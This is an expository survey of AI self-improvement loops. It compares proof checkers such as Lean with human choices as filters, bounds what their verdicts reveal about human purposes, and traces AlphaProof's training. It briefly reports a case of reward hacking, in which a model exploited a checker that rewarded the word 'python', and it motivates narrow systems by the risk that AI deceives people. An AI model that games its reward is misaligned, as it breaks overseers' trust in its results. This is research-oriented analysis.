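# Verifiers and people as filters in AI self-improvement loops: what accepted outputs reveal about human purposes

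## How an AI system trains on its own accepted outputs

In a self-improvement loop, an AI model called the generator produces outputs, a filter keeps some of them, and developers train the model on those. The filter may be a verifier, which is a program that accepts or rejects each output by a fixed rule, or it may be people who choose which outputs to accept. Developers use these loops largely because good human-written examples are scarce and because checking an attempt at a hard problem often takes far less work than writing a solution by hand.

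In the loop, the model learns only from outputs that pass the filter, so the filter's criteria affect what it learns. A proof that passes a proof-checking program is correct, but its acceptance may reveal nothing about why anyone wanted it. An output that a person accepted may carry purpose information, which is information about what people want from an output beyond meeting its stated specification. Some AI safety researchers want systems that are strong in one domain, such as mathematics, and know little about people, because a system that can predict what people believe and approve of is better able to deceive or manipulate them. Whether a self-improvement loop can produce such a narrow system depends on what the accepted outputs teach the model about people.

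### One round of the loop

A round starts with a list of task statements, which are the problems given to the generator, such as theorems to prove or bugs to fix. If a proof checker is the filter, each problem has to be in a language the checker can read, and translating it from ordinary language is called formalization. The generator then attempts every task, usually many times. It may write whole answers one after another (sampling), or a program may build an answer step by step, drawing several possible next steps from the generator and backing out of dead ends (search). Developers then adjust the model's parameters to make the outputs that the filter accepts more probable on the same and similar tasks. The next round runs the updated model on the same list.

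Suppose the list holds 1,000 theorems and the generator proves 300 of them in the first round. Training on those proofs might raise the count to 340 in the next round, and the 40 proofs it couldn't produce before become training data for the round after that. The process requires someone to supply the theorems, but not the proofs.

The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which the system draws many outputs, discards those that fail the filter and trains on the rest. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, used it on mathematics problems with known answers. In each round they took 1,024 problems, drew four answers to each from the model and trained it on the correct ones. Training maximises the sum of log π(y | x) over only the accepted pairs of task x and output y, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y on x.

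Expert iteration repeatedly searches for solutions, keeps the successful ones and trains the model on them. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the name in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, which applied the method to the board game Hex. A slow tree search served as the expert and a fast neural network as the apprentice. The network learned to imitate the moves the search chose, and the improved network then guided the next search towards better moves. In theorem proving the filter is cruder, because a search either ends in a complete proof or does not.

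Reinforcement learning can also train a model on its rejected outputs. In a common set-up, a correct output earns a reward of +1 and an incorrect one −1. Training maximises the average reward, which equals the probability of a correct output minus the probability of an incorrect one. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on only the correct answers or only the incorrect ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, learning from correct answers alone improved accuracy on a single try. But it narrowed the range of answers so much that, given more than eight tries per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original. Learning from incorrect answers alone improved results at nearly every number of tries up to 256. That probably depends on starting with a model that is already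 good at mathematics, because making a wrong answer less likely only moves probability to other answers that were already likely.

The value of training on rejected outputs is not fully settled. On the same model, Xiong and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 52.3% for plain rejection sampling and 56.3% for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that learns from both accepted and rejected answers. Two technical corrections raised rejection sampling to 56.1%. Some systems combine the approaches. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) trains a theorem prover on verified proofs only, then adds a stage that ranks each step of a finished proof above alternatives that raised an error or did not lead to a proof within the search budget.

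The choice between these methods does not matter much for the question of purpose. Reinforcement learning lets the system learn more from a proof checker's verdict, but a −1 is still a verdict on whether the proof is valid.

### Programs as filters

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and determines whether it establishes the stated theorem. Lean is the one that appears most often in this literature. A person or machine usually writes a Lean proof as a series of tactics, commands that each transform the remaining goal until nothing is left to prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives nearly the smallest possible example, proving that b = a from the assumption that a = b. A single tactic proves this by applying the symmetry of equality to the assumption. Lean translates the tactic into a fully explicit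 proof, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts that proof only if every step follows by the rules of the logic from the available definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. According to the explainer *What is the kernel?*, the designers kept the kernel small and separate to make the system more trustworthy. The tools that make Lean convenient to use can be large and have bugs without causing it to accept a false theorem.

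To a training loop all of this comes down to one number. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) defines a scoring function that equals 1 if a proof passes and 0 otherwise. (Lean also reports which tactics failed, and some training methods use that as well.)

A test suite checks software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. For a function that should return the median of a list, one test might supply 3, 1, 2 and expect 2. If every test uses a list of odd length, the suite will pass a function that returns nonsense for lists of even length. Unlike a proof, which holds for every case its theorem covers, a test suite checks only the inputs that somebody thought to write down. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled solutions to mathematics and programming problems, kept those that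 passed a yes-or-no check, trained on them, and repeated the process a few times. With Google's PaLM 2 models, this method clearly beat training on human-written solutions alone.

### People as filters, and their stand-ins

People's decisions to accept, merge, pick or approve outputs act as a human filter when developers use them to choose what a model learns from. For example, a programmer accepts an AI tool's suggested completion in the editor, or the maintainer of an open-source project merges a change that an AI agent wrote. A chatbot user picks one of two answers shown side by side, and a support manager approves an AI-drafted reply before it goes to the customer. These people need not think of themselves as training a model, and they are training one only if developers use their decisions in training.

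People are slow to judge outputs, so developers often use a model instead. A reward model is trained on human judgements, typically choices between two answers, to predict how people would rate a new one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes rejection sampling with a reward model as the filter and lists Meta's Llama 2 Chat and OpenAI's WebGPT among the systems that used it. An AI judge is a general language model with instructions on what to look for. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for agents that act in the physical world, describes generating four chains of reasoning for each question and using a language model to reject those that are incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. Reward models and AI judges are programs, but they don't belong in the same category as proof checkers, because a reward model predicts human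 approval and an AI judge applies standards from human writing and its instructions.

### A prover from 2022 and one from 2026

Polu, Han and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, ran an early loop of this kind and documented it in unusual detail in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022). Their generator was a language model with 774 million parameters, which they had trained first on web text, then on mathematical text and code, and then on human-written proofs from Lean's mathematics library.

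In each round, the current model ran proof searches on a fixed set of statements, about 25,000 in the main experiment. The team kept the searches that ended in a proof that Lean accepted and pooled their proof steps with those from all earlier rounds. They also removed duplicates, which they found important for keeping the process stable. They then trained a new model on this pool and the original human proofs, starting each time from the same base model rather than the latest one. Because of this restart, only the data passes from round to round, so an auditor who wants to know what the loop taught the model can, in principle, read all of that data.

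Failures played a small part in training. The team discarded searches that found no proof. Within successful searches, they used the goals that remained unproved as negative examples to teach the system a second skill, estimating how long a goal's proof would be. These estimates steered later searches towards short proofs.

Between the first and the ninth model, the share of library statements proved rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. On library theorems held back from training, the single-attempt success rate rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. By then more than 90% of the training data came from the model itself. On a separate set of machine-generated inequalities, graded by difficulty, the loop eventually proved six at the hardest level, for which it had been given no example proofs. Running more searches without retraining proved none at that level. The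 team also translated 327 textbook and competition problems into Lean by hand, and the loop solved 100 of them.

Provers still work this way. Kripner and Straka (2026) built *NanoProof*, a small open prover whose search closely follows that of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. It tries to prove statements sampled from a set of 96,967 that were machine-translated into Lean, stores every successful proof, trains on steps from the stored proofs mixed with some human-written proofs, and repeats. Before storing a proof, it tries deleting steps and checks whether the rest still holds. In one representative run, this shortened 59% of multi-step proofs. Unlike the 2022 loop, which restarted from a base model, NanoProof keeps training the same model. It solved 50.8% of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, using far less computing power than comparable systems. The strongest provers,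 which start from large language models, now solve nearly all of that set.

### Valid and wanted

A teacher wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes. The correct formal statement is that for every number n there is a prime greater than n. If the translator leaves off "greater than n", the statement says only that for every number n there is a prime. The generator can prove this by giving the prime 2, and the kernel accepts the proof, so the loop trains on it. The kernel is right that the proof is valid, but it cannot check whether the theorem is the one the teacher wanted.

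Lean's kernel accepts more than one proof that there is always a prime larger than n. The theorem is already in Lean's library, so a one-line proof that cites it will pass. A version of Euclid's argument will also pass. It multiplies together all the numbers up to n and adds one, and any prime factor of the result must exceed n. A teacher wants Euclid's argument because it shows the class why the theorem holds, while a programmer who needs the fact in the middle of a longer proof wants the single line.

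According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement." *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean, defines a misformalization as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. A misformalization can come from a mistake in translation, or from an informal problem that left a condition unstated or did not say what its author meant.

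Such cases occur in real systems. Polu and colleagues' model solved a formal version of a 1961 olympiad problem. In the original, contestants had to solve three equations and find the conditions under which the solutions are distinct positive numbers. The formal version supplies the conditions and requires only a proof that they must hold, which the team noted makes it a much weaker problem. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) connected general-purpose language models to Lean and ran them on research problems from the *Formal Conjectures* collection. Their system produced a short disproof of a formal statement of the Poincaré conjecture. The statement lacked a hypothesis. In the four-dimensional smooth version, this was the requirement that any two points of the space have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, and without it pathological spaces serve as counterexamples. The disproof was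 valid and useful for repairing the collection, but it had no bearing on the conjecture itself.

Even when a system proves the intended theorem, its proof may not be one that a person would have written. Polu and colleagues noticed that some of their models' proofs finished in one line, by giving a powerful automated tactic exactly the right hints, where a person would break the problem into parts. Others mixed useful steps with steps that did nothing, which rarely happens in human work. The kernel accepts a useless step as long as it is legal. Kripner and Straka prune many such steps from finished proofs to make them easier for people to read. That aim comes from the designers and is not part of the kernel's rule.

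## What a verifier's verdict and a person's verdict each add

A loop's training data can contain information about people even when a proof checker alone decides which outputs to accept. Most generators learned from human writing before the loop began, so their outputs resemble what people write. The task statements also show what somebody wanted proved or repaired. Finally, the filter may select outputs based on what people want from them.

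A fair comparison of filters has to count only what their verdicts add to what the generator and the tasks already supply. Suppose a loop that checks proofs in Lean has many versions of Euclid's argument about primes in its training data. They are there because the generator had learned from textbooks and because someone included the theorem in the list of tasks. Lean's kernel would also have accepted a one-line proof that cites the theorem from a library.

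### Measuring the three routes

We can use information theory to separate what a verdict reveals about human purposes from what the task statement and output already reveal. Let A be the verdict and H the human purpose, meaning everything people want from the outputs beyond what the task statements specify. The mutual information I(A; H) is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about H. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. I(A; H) is zero if A reveals nothing about H. Anything after a vertical bar is already known, so I(A; H | s, y) is what the verdict adds about H for someone who has read the statement s and the output y.

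Write G for the starting generator and S for the list of tasks. The full record of a loop consists of G, S, the outputs and the verdicts, and the chain rule of information theory splits its information about H like this:

I(record; H) = I(G; H) + I(S; H | G) + the sum over all verdicts Aᵢ of I(Aᵢ; H | G, S, yᵢ, earlier outputs and verdicts)

The generator contributes I(G; H), the tasks add I(S; H | G), and the sum is what the filter adds. The outputs have no term of their own because the current model always depends only on the starting generator, the tasks, the earlier outputs and verdicts, and chance. A new output therefore adds no information about H beyond what these already contain.

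For a generator that learned from web text, I(G; H) is probably by far the largest term. Replacing people with a proof checker removes only the filter's contribution and does not reduce I(G; H).

### How much a verdict can reveal

A public deterministic verifier applies a fixed rule that anyone can run, so A = v(s, y). Someone who has the statement and the output can work out the verdict, which means that receiving it adds nothing:

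I(A; H | s, y) = 0

Lean's kernel fits this description. A time limit might make a few verdicts depend on how busy the computer was, but that has nothing to do with anyone's purposes, so those verdicts still add no information about H. Because no verdict adds any, after any number of rounds the trained model holds no information about H beyond what the starting generator and the tasks contained.

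Another way to see this is to imagine a public that wants a quite different kind of proof. If the starting model and the tasks stay the same, the Lean loop runs exactly as before. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used the same kind of argument for a different purpose. They studied training in which a coin toss decides each reward, and proved that replacing one answer checker with another would leave the training unchanged, because no step uses the checker.

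Their experiments also show that a zero of this kind rules out little. They gave coin-toss rewards to an intermediate version of OLMo-2, an open language model, on synthetic arithmetic problems. Its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 26.8 percentage points on average over eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was unstable, and at some later stages of the model's development random rewards lowered accuracy. The rewards could not have taught the model which answers were right, but Mao and colleagues point out that an arithmetic question already determines its answer, so training can make the model better at working out the answer without supplying it. In the same way, a proof-checker loop cannot add information about people's purposes, but training might still change how well the model uses what it absorbed from human text, which the bound does not address.

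A hidden test suite, unlike a rule the generator can see, can reveal what its writer wanted. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the task statement does not mention lists of even length. Some programmers want the average of the two middle values and others want the lower one. If a hidden test supplies 1, 2, 3, 4 and expects 2.5, the suite will reject an otherwise sound function that returns 2. That rejection provides up to one bit of information about the writer's purpose, by showing which convention the writer wanted. Running the same test on another million functions reveals nothing more about that choice.

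In general, let T be the hidden suite. The verdicts depend on H only through T, so given the starting generator and the tasks, they can reveal at most I(T; H), however many there are. If a suite has 20 tests and each settles one question like the one about medians, the cap is 20 bits.

The cap holds even if the generator adapts its outputs to earlier verdicts. Statisticians face the same situation when they reuse one data set for many analyses, each shaped by the last. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, reviewed results showing that limiting the information released by earlier analyses limits the bias in later ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that, for a stricter measure than mutual information, the bounds for successive steps add up and later processing cannot raise them. One reason it gives for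 using the stricter measure is that mutual information is an average, so a low value does not rule out an occasional run that reveals much more.

The cap holds only while T stays fixed. If developers add tests between rounds, the cap rises. If they show the tests to the generator, the suite becomes part of the task statement, and the generator gets the same information from the tasks instead of the verdicts.

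A person's verdict depends on the statement, the output and what the person wants. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on feedback for reasoning models, notes that a two-valued reward can convey at most one bit about anything. A choice among K outputs can convey up to log₂ K bits, so picking one image out of four conveys at most two bits. More generally, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that if people's preferences reach a system only through a k-bit message, the objective the system builds from it contains at most k bits about those preferences. A series of n yes-or-no verdicts is an n-bit message, so it reveals at most n bits about what people want.

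An accept-or-reject verdict usually reveals less than the maximum of one bit. If reviewers accept 90% of what they see, a verdict carries at most 0.47 bits, because an acceptance was already likely. It carries even less if the reviewers are inconsistent. Later verdicts also often repeat what earlier ones revealed. Suppose reviewers prefer either short proofs or long ones by two to one, and nobody knows which. A single choice between a short and a long proof then gives about 0.08 bits of information about which they prefer. After a hundred such choices, the answer is almost certain, and further choices add almost nothing.

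With a human filter, the total information about what people want still grows as long as new tasks and new users bring wants that earlier verdicts did not settle. A reviewer can answer a new question with every output, while the writer of a test suite answered a fixed set in advance.

These results also assume that people stay out of the loop in other ways. Suppose a developer trains eight models with a proof checker and keeps a favourite. By Mao and colleagues' calculation for selecting among runs, that human choice can add at most three bits. They note that even one bit can be enough to select a perfect candidate over a poor one, so the number of bits measures how much a filter could reveal about people, but not how far it moves the model.

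### Retraining on what a verifier accepts

An idealized loop that treats each task separately makes it easier to see where the process leads. In every round, the generator draws unlimited outputs from its current distribution pₜ(y), the filter keeps some, and the new model reproduces the distribution of the kept outputs exactly.

An exact verifier has v(y) = 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. Retraining gives

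pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) · v(y) / Zₜ

where Zₜ is the share of outputs that the verifier accepted. The wrong outputs disappear, and the correct ones all grow by the same factor. On a second pass the verifier accepts everything, so Z is 1 and nothing changes.

Suppose that for some theorem 60% of the generator's proofs are wrong, 30% are correct and long, and 10% are correct and short. Lean accepts the correct 40%, of which 75% are long and 25% are short, and further rounds of the loop don't change these shares. Long proofs are three times as common as short ones both before and after filtering, so the ratio comes from the generator, which may have learned it from textbooks.

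Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) made this distribution an explicit training target in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Among all distributions that never give a wrong answer, it is the closest to the starting model by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They also related it to reinforcement learning, which commonly rewards correct answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal result approaches the same filtered distribution.

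If developers drop the penalty, the target is no longer unique. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) proved in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any distribution lying wholly on correct outputs maximizes the reward. In the example, only long outputs, only short outputs and any mixture of the two all get the same perfect score of 1.

### Retraining on what people pick

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory for a human filter in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. One of their motivating examples was Midjourney, which generates four images for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the public data set JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. A model later trained on that data learns from the users' choices, whether or not anyone intended it to.

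In their model, the generator draws K outputs and a person picks one. The chance of picking output x is proportional to its weight w(x) = e^r(x), where r(x) is the person's rating. If a short proof has weight 2 and a long one weight 1, a person who sees one of each picks the short one two times in three. The next model trains on the picks alone, which gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · E[ K · w(x) / (w(x) + total weight of the other K − 1 outputs) ]

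where E averages over the other outputs that might have come up. The multiplier can never exceed K, so showing people only a few candidates limits how far one round can go. When K is large, the total weight of the rivals settles close to its average, and the multiplier becomes w(x) divided by the average weight. Each round then simply multiplies the distribution by e^r and rescales it. After t rounds,

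pₜ(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x))

Standard preference training gives the same formula. It maximizes the average rating minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and the solution is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β). So t rounds of picking from many candidates are equivalent to preference training with β = 1/t. Nobody in the loop writes down a rating or trains a reward model, but each round has the same effect as lowering β. In the limit, only the highest-rated outputs remain, in the proportions in which the starting model produced them. A verifier loop stops once every output is correct, while this loop stops only when people like every output equally well.

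In the example, suppose people choose among the proofs left after Lean has removed the wrong ones, and prefer short proofs to long ones two to one. The ratio of short to long proofs starts at 1 to 3 and doubles every round, so this mild preference raises the share of short proofs from 25% to 40% after one round, 73% after three and 99.7% after ten. If people see only two proofs at a time, the share still approaches 100%, but more slowly, reaching 31% after one round, 46% after three and 92% after ten.

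*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) gives a way to distinguish such narrowing from ordinary learning. It measures the effective number of distinct valid solutions, weighting each by how common it is among the correct outputs. In the example, this number stays at about 1.75 when Lean removes the wrong proofs, because the mix of correct proofs does not change. Ten rounds of human picks reduce it to 1.02.

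Now the loop runs without a verifier. One wrong proof makes up 5% of the starting outputs and has weight 4, because people find it more persuasive than any other proof. The other wrong proofs, 55% of the starting outputs, are clumsy and have weight ½. Short and long correct proofs keep their weights of 2 and 1.

| Rounds of human picks | Lean first: short correct proofs | No verifier: persuasive wrong proof | No verifier: all correct proofs |
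|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 21% | 51% |
| 3 | 73% | 73% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The loop converges on the persuasive wrong proof, although the share of correct proofs rises at first, from 40% to 51%, because people pass over the clumsy errors. A developer who checked accuracy after one round would conclude that the human filter was working. Starting with fewer persuasive proofs would only delay the outcome, since their ratio to short correct proofs doubles every round. If Lean filters the proofs first, the persuasive proof has probability zero before any person sees it, and human ratings can't raise that probability.

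Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on small colour images from ten classes, with an image classifier in place of the people. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and simulated picks kept 2,500. When the rating was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

Mixing older data back in slows this down. They proved that when people choose among K outputs, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if the picked outputs make up less than 1/K of each round's training set (under a quarter when K is four). This condition is sufficient but strict. In their image experiment, the picked outputs made up a third of the data, and the ten classes stayed roughly even while the average rating still rose.

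The theory assumes that people's ratings are fixed and their picks are sincere. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets the ratings change along with the model, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) lets some of the picks be malicious.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

An imperfect verifier accepts output y with some probability a(y) between 0 and 1. Retraining on the accepted outputs multiplies the distribution by a(y), so a(y) acts as a weight, just as e^(r(y)) does when people pick from many candidates. Weights between 0 and 1 compound with each pass. An exact verifier gives every output a weight of 0 or 1, so it has no further effect after the first pass.

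Repeated filtering helps if the checker's errors have nothing to do with style. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones. If 60% of the proofs are wrong at the start, that share falls to 33%, 14% and 5% over three rounds, and long proofs remain three times as common as short ones. But suppose a checker runs under a time limit on a busy machine, and accepts 90% of short correct proofs and 60% of long ones. The share of short proofs then rises from 25% to 95% in ten rounds. Although nobody had any preference, the result looks as though reviewers had preferred short proofs by three to two.

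In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning with a noisy verifier. They defined J as the share of correct outputs the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. In their model, wrong outputs take over if J is below zero and die out if it is above zero, in which case noise affects only how fast this happens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise, and the outcome switched at J = 0, as predicted.

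That analysis treats all wrong outputs alike, but real errors often have a pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs. In one of the studies, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model had found an output that always earned the reward, which is a simple form of reward hacking.

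*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts how patterned errors will affect training. An average can also hide problems when training goes well. With real but leaky test suites, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that wrong programs did not become more common overall, yet close to half of the reward given to programs the suite should have rejected went to programs with real bugs.

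Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest theory of retraining with an imperfect verifier, whether a person or a model, in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They worked with linear regression, in which the model estimates a list of coefficients θ* from noisy data. The verifier has its own values for the coefficients, θc, which they call its knowledge centre, and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what θc predicts. Each round, the model generates data, the verifier filters it and the model refits. Yi and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling noise, the estimate's distance from θc shrinks by a constant factor each round, and that the estimate converges to θc if the number of accepted points keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit.

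Early results can therefore mislead. Filtering improves the estimate at once by removing scatter from the data, but the verifier's own error causes harm later. The model keeps improving if θc equals the truth, but if θc is slightly off, the model improves, levels off and may get worse, much as the share of correct proofs rose and then fell in the loop without a verifier.

Yi and colleagues saw the same pattern outside the linear setting. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, a standard measure of image error fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on those 60,000 images. The gains stopped early or reversed with weaker verifiers. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved in the early rounds,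 then levelled off.

Their result is consistent with the cap on hidden test suites. The verifier's knowledge centre is fixed, so repeated verdicts can reveal only what it contains. If the verifier is a program whose centre contains nothing derived from people, the loop cannot learn about people from it. If the verifier is a person, or a model trained on human judgements, the loop ends at what that person or model believes. The proof assumes a single true set of coefficients, which the team acknowledges may not exist for natural language.

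### Where the idealization fails

In the idealized loop, one pass through an exact verifier is enough. Yi and colleagues found that their regression model does not reach the truth in one round, even with a perfect verifier and unlimited data, because the refitted model cannot represent a distribution with a piece cut out. Its centre shifts, but it generates the same spread of noise as before, so the verifier has new outputs to reject. Large language models are far more flexible, but they too only approximate the accepted outputs, and some wrong ones return every round.

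Real loops also sample a limited number of outputs. Suppose a model trains on just four accepted proofs of the theorem and copies their proportions exactly. If short proofs start at 25%, there is a 32% chance that all four are long, in which case the short proof disappears after one round. The expected share of short proofs is still 25%, but over many rounds chance alone will eliminate one kind or the other.

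Reinforcement learning also favours whatever is already common. Lochab and colleagues showed that under GRPO, a common correct solution turns up more often in each batch, so it gets more reinforcement and becomes more common still, until other correct solutions hardly ever appear. In a toy environment with three correct outputs, the one that was most likely at the start came to dominate, and when all three started equally likely, which one dominated was arbitrary. Rad and colleagues derived the same winner-take-all outcome. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that the bias towards already likely solutions persists even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

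So a loop with a perfect proof checker may well drift from 75% long proofs towards 100%. Human reviewers who preferred long proofs would produce the same drift. If a model's style becomes more uniform, that is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what people want, since it may have only exaggerated its starting habits. If those habits came from textbooks, the outputs will even look more conventional.

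How far the drift goes depends on the training objective, which developers choose. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares two ways of measuring the distance from the starting model and finds that one leaves a single style of solution and the other several. Kruszewski and colleagues built an adjustable version and tried it on theorem proving in Lean. At one end of the range, the model was most likely to succeed on a single attempt, and at the other it proved the most theorems when given 256 attempts at each. Lochab and colleagues added a penalty that spreads probability evenly over the correct answers. In the example, that would move the mix towards half long and half short, whichever was more common in the textbooks, though the model might still represent the old tendency internally.

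The idealization also treats tasks as independent, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Mao and colleagues tested this by replacing the arithmetic questions with random strings, keeping the instruction to solve a maths problem, and rewarding answers by coin toss. On real problems held back from training, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. If tasks were independent, training on random strings could not have changed the answers to real questions.

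Polu and colleagues' loop proved inequalities at a level where searching without retraining had proved none, presumably because this kind of transfer from easier theorems made the harder proofs likely enough to find. Such transfer weakens a limit in the formulas, where an output that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues present this limit as a barrier that such training cannot cross. Transfer also extends the effect of human verdicts. If people pick short proofs for a few hundred theorems, the model's proofs of theorems that nobody reviewed will probably get shorter too. The information bounds still hold, because they cover the whole record of the loop and do not treat tasks separately.

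Finally, correctness may go together with human style. Suppose half of a generator's proofs follow textbook patterns and half are unconventional. The textbook-style proofs are correct 50% of the time, because the generator has seen many like them, and the unconventional ones 20% of the time. Of the proofs that pass Lean, 71% then follow textbook patterns. Ferbach and colleagues saw something similar when they rated their images by the classifier's confidence, regardless of which class it assigned. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew more and more uneven.

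A purely formal loop can therefore make a model write more like a person than it did before. This is consistent with I(A; H | s, y) = 0, because Lean's verdict still adds no information about H for someone who has the whole proof, and the loop would have made the same shift even if the public disliked textbook proofs.

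## Running the loop with a proof checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems mostly from its own proofs, with Lean as the filter. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's training in enough detail to trace what people put into it. Lean's verdicts give no information about what people want, so anything the system learns about that must come from the text it first learned from, the problems it works on or the rules its designers wrote.

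### From text to a first prover

AlphaProof's generator is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. It takes the current state of a Lean proof (the known facts and remaining goals), suggests tactics to try next, and estimates how many steps are left.

In the first stage, the network trained as an ordinary language model, learning to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of public code and mathematical writing. It went through them roughly 50 times. The team excluded all Lean code so that the network could not memorize formal proofs of its test problems. They note that the broad web corpus used at this stage may have included discussions of old competition problems. Such discussions often show which solutions people find elegant or hard to follow.

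In the second stage the network imitated human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It trained on about 300,000 pairs, each containing a proof state and the tactic a human author applied there. This stage lasted only 500 steps of 4,096 pairs, or about seven passes over the set. The same pairs gave the network its first estimates of how long a proof would be.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes the Mathlib library as carefully checked by human experts. Mathlib's proofs have therefore passed a human filter, and the reviewers presumably cared about more than whether the kernel accepted a proof. AlphaProof starts by imitating the proofs they accepted.

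### Eighty million problems

The loop also needs theorems to prove, but people have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. The team therefore gathered about a million ordinary-language problems and trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, to translate them into Lean.

Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand, from pre-algebra to olympiad level, and explained their reasoning step by step for about 50 of them. Gemini wrote similar explanations for other problems, which brought the set to roughly 7,000 examples. The translator then went through its own self-improvement loop. It repeatedly translated problems that already had an expert translation, and a low-powered AlphaProof tried to prove each new version equivalent to the expert's. The translations it proved equivalent became training data, and the set grew to about 70,000 examples.

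Lean is the filter in this smaller loop too, but here its verdicts carry information about people. The expert versions work like a hidden test suite, because they record what human translators took each problem to mean. The translator can learn those interpretations from the verdicts, but only as far as the expert versions record them. The test can pass wrong translations because any two theorems are logically equivalent. A strong enough prover could certify a statement about triangles as equivalent to one about primes by proving both. Keeping the prover weak probably helps, because it can then confirm only fairly obvious equivalences.

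The team also asked a panel of about three Lean experts to compare versions of the translator on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 50 from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The experts judged whether each translation was correct and which of two translations they preferred. To the extent that their answers decided which translator the team used, the experts were a human filter for translators but not for proofs.

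The final translator got 60% of the IMO problems right at the first attempt (81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics) and 64% of the Putnam problems. The team generated many translations of each problem to raise the chance that at least one was correct, which turned the million originals into about 80 million Lean statements. This took about 100,000 TPU-days (days of computing on one of Google's AI chips), compared with about 80,000 for the main training loop.

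Hubert and colleagues kept the mistranslations, pointing out that every translation is a valid problem to prove or disprove, however unfaithful it is to the original. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. If the translator requires only one of the numbers to be odd, the resulting statement is false, and AlphaProof can disprove it with 1 + 2 = 3. If the translator instead writes that the sum of two even numbers is even, the statement is true and AlphaProof can prove it. Neither statement matches the original problem, but the disproof and the proof are both correct mathematics that the network can learn from.

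Training therefore never requires knowledge of what the author meant. By contrast, a system could hardly learn to do what people ask if a large share of its instructions were wrong.

The statements still contain information about people. Contest organizers chose most problems of this kind because they were hard but solvable, and the faithful translations preserve those choices.

### What "interestingness" means

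A program called the matchmaker selects the statement AlphaProof attempts next and randomly assigns it to be proved or disproved, with equal probability. The matchmaker gives priority to problems with high "interestingness", which is based on past results rather than mathematical taste. A problem counts as interesting if AlphaProof has attempted it fewer than eight times, or if some recent attempts succeeded and others failed.

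In the settings Hubert and colleagues list, an interesting problem has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.1 if repeated attempts fail to solve the problem, and to 0.001 after twelve proofs in a row. A disproved statement gets a weight of zero, so the matchmaker never selects it again.

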